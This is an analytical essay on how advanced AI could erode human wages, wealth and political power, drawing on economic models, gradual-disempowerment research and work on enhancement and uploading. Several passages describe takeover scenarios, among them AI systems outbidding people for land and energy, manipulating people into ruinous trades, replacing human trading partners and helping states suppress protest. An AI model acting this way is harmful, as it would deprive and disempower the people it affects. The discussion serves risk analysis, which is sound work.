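People could still have work even if AI were better than them at everything. Economists say that someone has a comparative advantage in an activity if they give up less to do it than a trading partner would. Suppose an hour of machine time produces 100 translations or ten designs, and an hour of a person's time produces two translations or one design. The machine is better at both, but each design means ten fewer translations if the machine makes it and only two fewer if the person does. Both sides gain if the person designs and the machine translates.

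The person can gain a lot from this trade and still earn too little to live on. If anyone can rent another machine for $1 an hour, nobody will pay more than ten cents for a design, because a machine can make one in a tenth of an hour. The person therefore earns ten cents an hour, which is five times what they could earn by translating but not enough to buy lunch. Epoch AI also points out that comparative advantage guarantees that both sides benefit from trade, but doesn't guarantee that the benefit is enough to live on.

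The designer's pay depends on the price of machine time. At $500 an hour, the designer would earn $50. In Restrepo's model of an economy where AI can do all useful work, wages end up no higher than the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. He distinguishes *bottleneck* work, such as producing energy and food, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, such as hospitality or literature, which does not. AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Employers leave some supplementary work to people because the computers are more valuable elsewhere.

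Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo as saying that average wages would be higher than before such AI existed, provided that "compute and human skill are the only scarce resources". Labour's share of total income would still fall to zero, because wages would stop growing while computing power kept growing. In his model, this share cannot exceed the fraction of all computation done by human brains. He cites estimates that a brain performs up to $10^{18}$ operations a second and that the world's computers might eventually perform $10^{54}$. Eight billion brains would then supply about one part in $10^{26}$ of all computation.

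Epoch AI is gloomier because it expects land and energy to be scarce too. Its argument uses a standard formula for output,

$$Y=A\,L^{a}K^{b}W^{c},\qquad a+b+c=1,$$

where $L$ is labour, $K$ is capital such as factories, $W$ is land and $A$ is the level of technology. AI workers count as labour if they can do everything that people do. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output.

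For example, suppose that $a=0.6$, $b=0.3$ and $c=0.1$, and that AI multiplies both labour and capital by 1,000 while the amount of land stays the same. Wages halve, changing by a factor of $1000^{-0.1}$, while rent for land rises by a factor of $1000^{0.9}$, or about 500. If technology also becomes ten times as productive, wages rise fivefold, but rent rises about 5,000-fold. Better technology raises wages and rent by the same factor, so in either case a day's wage rents only a thousandth as much land as before.

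Workers in this example could afford more films and medicines but less wheat. They would be better off only if they could manage with far less land, perhaps because new methods of producing food needed hardly any. Competition from AI would also remove the limit on how far wages can fall. When wages fell below subsistence in the past, workers died and the shortage of labour pushed wages up again. AI workers, which need only hardware and electricity, would prevent that shortage.

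The article puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three within a century. These are one writer's guesses, and the writer adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

Horses had no such income. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for handling AI as capable as people, cites the economic historian Gregory Clark on the decline of working horses in Britain. Their number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924, after the internal combustion engine spread. Clark remarks that all the horses could have stayed in work at some wage, but that wage would not have paid for their feed. The comparison is a good reason not to rely on wages, but it is less useful for predicting what happens to people who own land, shares or the machines themselves.

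### Living on capital

Hanson expected people to live on such property, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads. He advised readers to diversify, and suggested that financial markets should let people trade part of their future wages for shares. They would have to do this early, because once buyers expected AI to take most jobs, they would pay very little for a claim on future wages.

The ownership Hanson assumes does not exist today. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% hold no stocks. The poorer half of Americans keep about half of their wealth in housing, which contributes almost nothing to making computers or robots. The price of a median house would buy more than 400 acres of Montana pasture, which might become valuable for solar panels, but few homeowners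 could make that trade and still have somewhere to live.

Until now, inequality from saving has tended to correct itself. When rich people built more factories, the factories needed workers, so wages rose and returns on capital fell. Trammell and Patel expect this correction to stop once machines can do the workers' jobs. Whoever saves the largest share of their income and earns the best returns would then own a growing part of the world's wealth. They think only a global, highly progressive tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich became far more generous than they have ever been.

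Suppose ordinary people begin with half of all wealth and a second group owns the rest. Both earn 10% a year on their wealth. The second group reinvests everything, while ordinary people spend enough that their wealth grows by only 3% a year.

| Year | Ordinary people's wealth | Other owners' wealth | Ordinary people's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 50% |
| 25 | 2.1 | 11 | 16% |
| 50 | 4.4 | 117 | 3.6% |
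| 75 | 9.2 | 1,272 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 19.2 | 13,781 | 0.1% |

After 50 years, ordinary people are more than four times as rich, but they hold only 3.6% of total wealth. They have done well if they spend their money on goods that the economy can keep producing more of, but how much they can buy of something in fixed supply, such as land, depends on their share of the total. Because both groups bid for the same land, ordinary people can afford only about a fourteenth of what they used to own. Nobody has taken anything from them, yet the result resembles the earlier calculation for a fixed pool of hardware.

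Bostrom would count the ordinary people as outcompeted even though they survive, because their share keeps shrinking. He considers this outcome a disaster too, because the winners would use up space, sunlight and matter that might have supported lives worth living. Someone who mainly wants security for the people alive today could accept it, but that security lasts only while food and housing remain affordable. If land prices rise faster than incomes, the ordinary people can lose what they own and die out.

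The ordinary people in this example fall behind for financial rather than biological reasons. If they spent 1% of their wealth each year instead of 7%, they would still hold 39% of the total after 50 years. They would have only a seventh as much to live on at first, but after about 34 years they would be spending more than under the original plan. A rich family or a national investment fund could do this, but a quarter of Americans have nothing to invest. The owners who pull ahead might also be human, so unenhanced humans could own nearly all the wealth even if most people had very little.

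### Whether property would stay protected

In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi points out that they implicitly assume the world will go on supporting human life at all. A share certificate is useful only if somebody enforces it, so Bostrom's worry about theft applies here. Theft could go in both directions, but Bostrom expects more property to flow to the more productive side. His doubts about changing values and free riding apply even to people who keep their property.

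Hanson thinks revolt is less likely than it sounds. Short people could agree to kill all the tall people, but they don't, partly because nobody knows which group would be next. Groups that live and trade together also seldom go to war with each other. He therefore recommended letting uploads live and work among ordinary people under the same laws, and warned against treating them as property or taxing them especially heavily. By his account, if AI systems need contracts and property law to deal with one another, they have a reason to keep the law intact.

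Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a related hope that AI systems might let humanity retire, much as young workers let the old keep their savings even though they could join forces and take them. A clear weakness of this comparison is that young people expect to grow old and many of them love someone who is old, whereas no AI system will become human. But an AI system can expect to become obsolete, possibly within a year. It might therefore support laws that protect the property of those who are no longer useful, though whether those laws also protected people would depend on who wrote them.

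Laws against theft would not prevent people from losing their property through legal sales. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that a much cleverer trader could talk people into one bad bargain after another, or sell them something addictive, until they had almost nothing left. They also doubt that gains from trade would keep people safe, because a stronger partner could remove the people it traded with and replace them with better workers.

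A vote is one of the few assets that growth in AI does not dilute, since a person whose share of wealth falls from 50% to 3.6% still has one vote. But Hanson advises treating copyable minds as equals, and if AI systems or uploads could vote too, whoever copied themselves fastest could win elections. Hanson saw that the principle of one vote per person might have to change. A society could let AI systems own property and sign contracts but not vote, though they might resent it.

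Weaker agents might find protection in an alliance like Bostrom's winning coalition, whose members might bind themselves permanently by letting others scan their minds or alter their motives. An unenhanced person could not offer this kind of commitment, but the stronger partner's promise matters most, and software may be easier to bind than a brain. People would have to make the agreement while they still had something the other side wanted.

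### Gradual disempowerment

Bostrom's thieves act deliberately, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seeking power. They give two reasons why economies, states and cultures mostly serve people today. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems need people's labour to function. Kulveit and colleagues think the need for labour matters more, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

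In the United States, wages make up about 60% of national income and consumer spending about 70%, so the economy consists largely of people making things for other people. If AI does the work, wages stop funding that spending, and companies have less reason to produce what people need. Workers and employers might also stop paying for training for an occupation as soon as they expected AI to take it over, which would make the takeover more likely.

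Governments could also come to need their citizens less. They have educated their citizens and given them political rights partly because they needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI companies to *rentier states*, whose rulers live on income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. AI could also help such a state predict protests and stop them before they start.

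Culture also changes through a kind of selection. Ideas, including harmful ones, spread from person to person, but an ideology that ruined its followers has tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, translated and recommended most of what people read, an idea could keep spreading even if it destroyed the people who believed it.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome, much as Bostrom distinguishes a shrinking share from extinction. Under *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable while machines carry out most economic activity for their own purposes. Under *absolute disempowerment*, AI outbids people for land and energy, and the supply chains for human necessities decline for lack of customers, though entertainment might remain very cheap.

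Each remedy can weaken another protection. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This replaces lost wages, but citizens then depend on the state for their living, and the state no longer needs their taxes. Giving each person shares in AI companies would make them less dependent than a monthly payment would, because it is harder for a government to confiscate property than to cut a benefit. The shares would still protect people only if courts enforced their ownership.

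Kulveit and colleagues also think that building obedient AI would not be enough. Suppose every landowner has a perfectly loyal AI agent that rents out the land to whoever pays most, and the highest bidders are data centres. Every agent has obeyed its owner, and every owner is richer, but less and less land is growing food. People without land may have loyal agents too, but they don't have enough money for those agents to outbid a data centre.

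Loyal AI could still help people act together. An agent could read a thousand-page bill, explain how it would affect its owner and find other people with the same interests. People have regulated companies far richer than themselves, and disempowerment that took decades would leave time to react. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the pressure would come from all sides at once, since companies could use their wealth to influence both laws and public opinion.

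Rentier states are weaker evidence than they appear to be. Norway had been a democracy for generations before it found oil, and it stayed one. Good institutions can apparently survive income that does not depend on citizens' labour. But Norway still needed Norwegians as doctors, officials and soldiers, so its case does not show what would happen to a state that could manage without them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume technical progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment or political unrest could interrupt that progress. A government facing millions of angry voters who had lost their jobs might slow AI development, if those voters still had enough power to sway the government.

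### The cost of supporting people

Bostrom's argument about competition between countries also applies to the cost of supporting people. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a November 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, imagines two countries run by AI, where people contribute nothing to the economy. One country focuses on its people's pleasure and falls behind a rival that invests more in resources and technology. The rival may conquer it, and might eventually get rid of its own people as well. The article recommends that humans try to remain economically useful.

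The strength of this argument depends on whether people's needs grow with the economy. Suppose two countries start with equal output, and each country's output grows every year by 10% of the amount it reinvests. One has no people to support, so it reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year. The other gives its people 10% of its output every year, so it grows by 9%. After about 250 years, its output is a tenth of the first country's.

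Now suppose that its people receive a fixed amount, equal to 10% of the first year's output, and never ask for more. If output starts at $Y_0$ and people consume $C$ each year, output after $t$ years is

$$Y_t=C+(Y_0-C)\,1.1^{\,t}.$$

The rival's output is $1.1^{\,t}\,Y_0$. The ratio of the caring country's output to the rival's approaches $1-C/Y_0$, or 90%, and never falls below it. The caring country loses about one year's growth and then keeps pace indefinitely, because the fixed cost soon becomes a trivial share of its output.

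Low human needs are thus a good reply to the argument about rival states, with some conditions. People would have to accept a standard of living that was comfortable but rose far more slowly than total output. The reply is also stronger the more the economy grows before resources run out. Supporting people would cost 0.01% of output if growth stopped after a thousandfold increase, but would still cost 10% if it stopped today. A government would also need a reason to pay even a small cost. Someone with power would have to want people to live well, or be unable to refuse them. In Lo and Zhao's model, whether humans survive also depends on how much the other AI activity harms them.

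Scientific American raises the hope that people might keep an ecological niche. Bacteria did not disappear when animals evolved, and some now live in animals' guts. Machines do not need oxygen or food, so people might persuade them to mine the outer planets, collect solar energy there and leave the Earth alone. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the sun's light, so the machines would give up very little in the long run. In the short run, however, the mines, power stations and factories they would need to get started are all on Earth.

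### Enhancement and uploading

People might also try to keep up by changing themselves. Sotala and Yampolskiy review proposals to connect computers directly to the brain, replace parts of the body step by step, or move the mind onto a computer, which is called uploading. The roboticist Hans Moravec suggested uploading as a way to keep pace with AI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected brain–computer interfaces to come first, then tiny robots inside the brain, and finally full uploading.

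A brain connected to a computer still works at the speed of a brain. Suppose a task takes an unaided person 20 hours, and a computer can take over all but one hour of it. However fast the computer becomes, the pair still need at least an hour. If an AI system working alone finishes in a minute, the person can match it only by doing less than a thousandth of the original work, and it is then hard to say that the person is doing the task. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis similarly argued that the biological part of such a hybrid would become insignificant. Kurzweil, who favours these connections, thought they would keep people level with AI for only a couple more decades.

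Uploading would remove this limit, since an emulated brain could run as fast as its hardware allowed, so Sotala and Yampolskiy consider it the most promising form of enhancement. But it might come too late, as AI is so far well ahead of uploading. They cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought it easier to work out the principles of flight and build a Boeing 747 than to enlarge a living bird until it could carry passengers. As a point in uploading's favor, they note that someone who knows no architecture may find it easier to copy a sound house than to design one.

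Uploads who arrived later might still be at a disadvantage. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected engineers to find AI easier to modify than a human mind, because the brain did not evolve to be easy to edit. The gap is narrower in one respect for today's AI systems, because developers train them and do not fully understand how they work inside. But developers can retrain a model and discard the result if it goes wrong, while doing the same to a copy of an upload would mean experimenting on a person.

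Early uploads could be valuable even if they fell behind later. A trusted team of uploaded researchers running at 1,000 times normal speed would have 1,000 years of working time in one year to spend on making AI safe. The team would also have an enormous advantage over everybody else, so the people who chose its members would have to be very sure they could trust them.

People who enhanced themselves to keep up might lose what they had hoped to preserve. Brains joined to very different kinds of software could develop what the engineer Kevin Warwick called "cyborg values", distinct from ordinary human ones. Uploads that linked their minds, as the two halves of a brain are linked, might gain so much that most separate people eventually disappeared. The extreme case is Bostrom's uploads, who hand over one mental function after another until nobody is conscious. Selection makes such losses more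 likely because the enhanced people willing to give up the most can keep up the longest.

Some changes would not be losses. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that later generations have often had different values from earlier ones, and a world of uploads might enjoy different things. Someone who wants human curiosity and friendship to continue may not mind if they continue in uploads. But an upload's success doesn't help people who want their grandchildren to grow up in human bodies, unless the upload uses its power to protect them.

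An ordinary brain is slow and impossible to back up, but nobody can overwrite it from a distance. An attacker who took over the computer running an upload could replace the upload with a copy of somebody loyal to the attacker, perhaps without anyone noticing. One flaw in a widely used program might expose millions of uploaded people at once.

Enhancement therefore looks more useful for protecting unenhanced people than for matching AI. Judges, inspectors and voters with better memories, or with direct access to reliable AI advice, could supervise fast systems for longer without doing the work themselves. They would need enough understanding to notice when something was going wrong and enough authority to stop it, but they would not need to outcompete AI for computing power.
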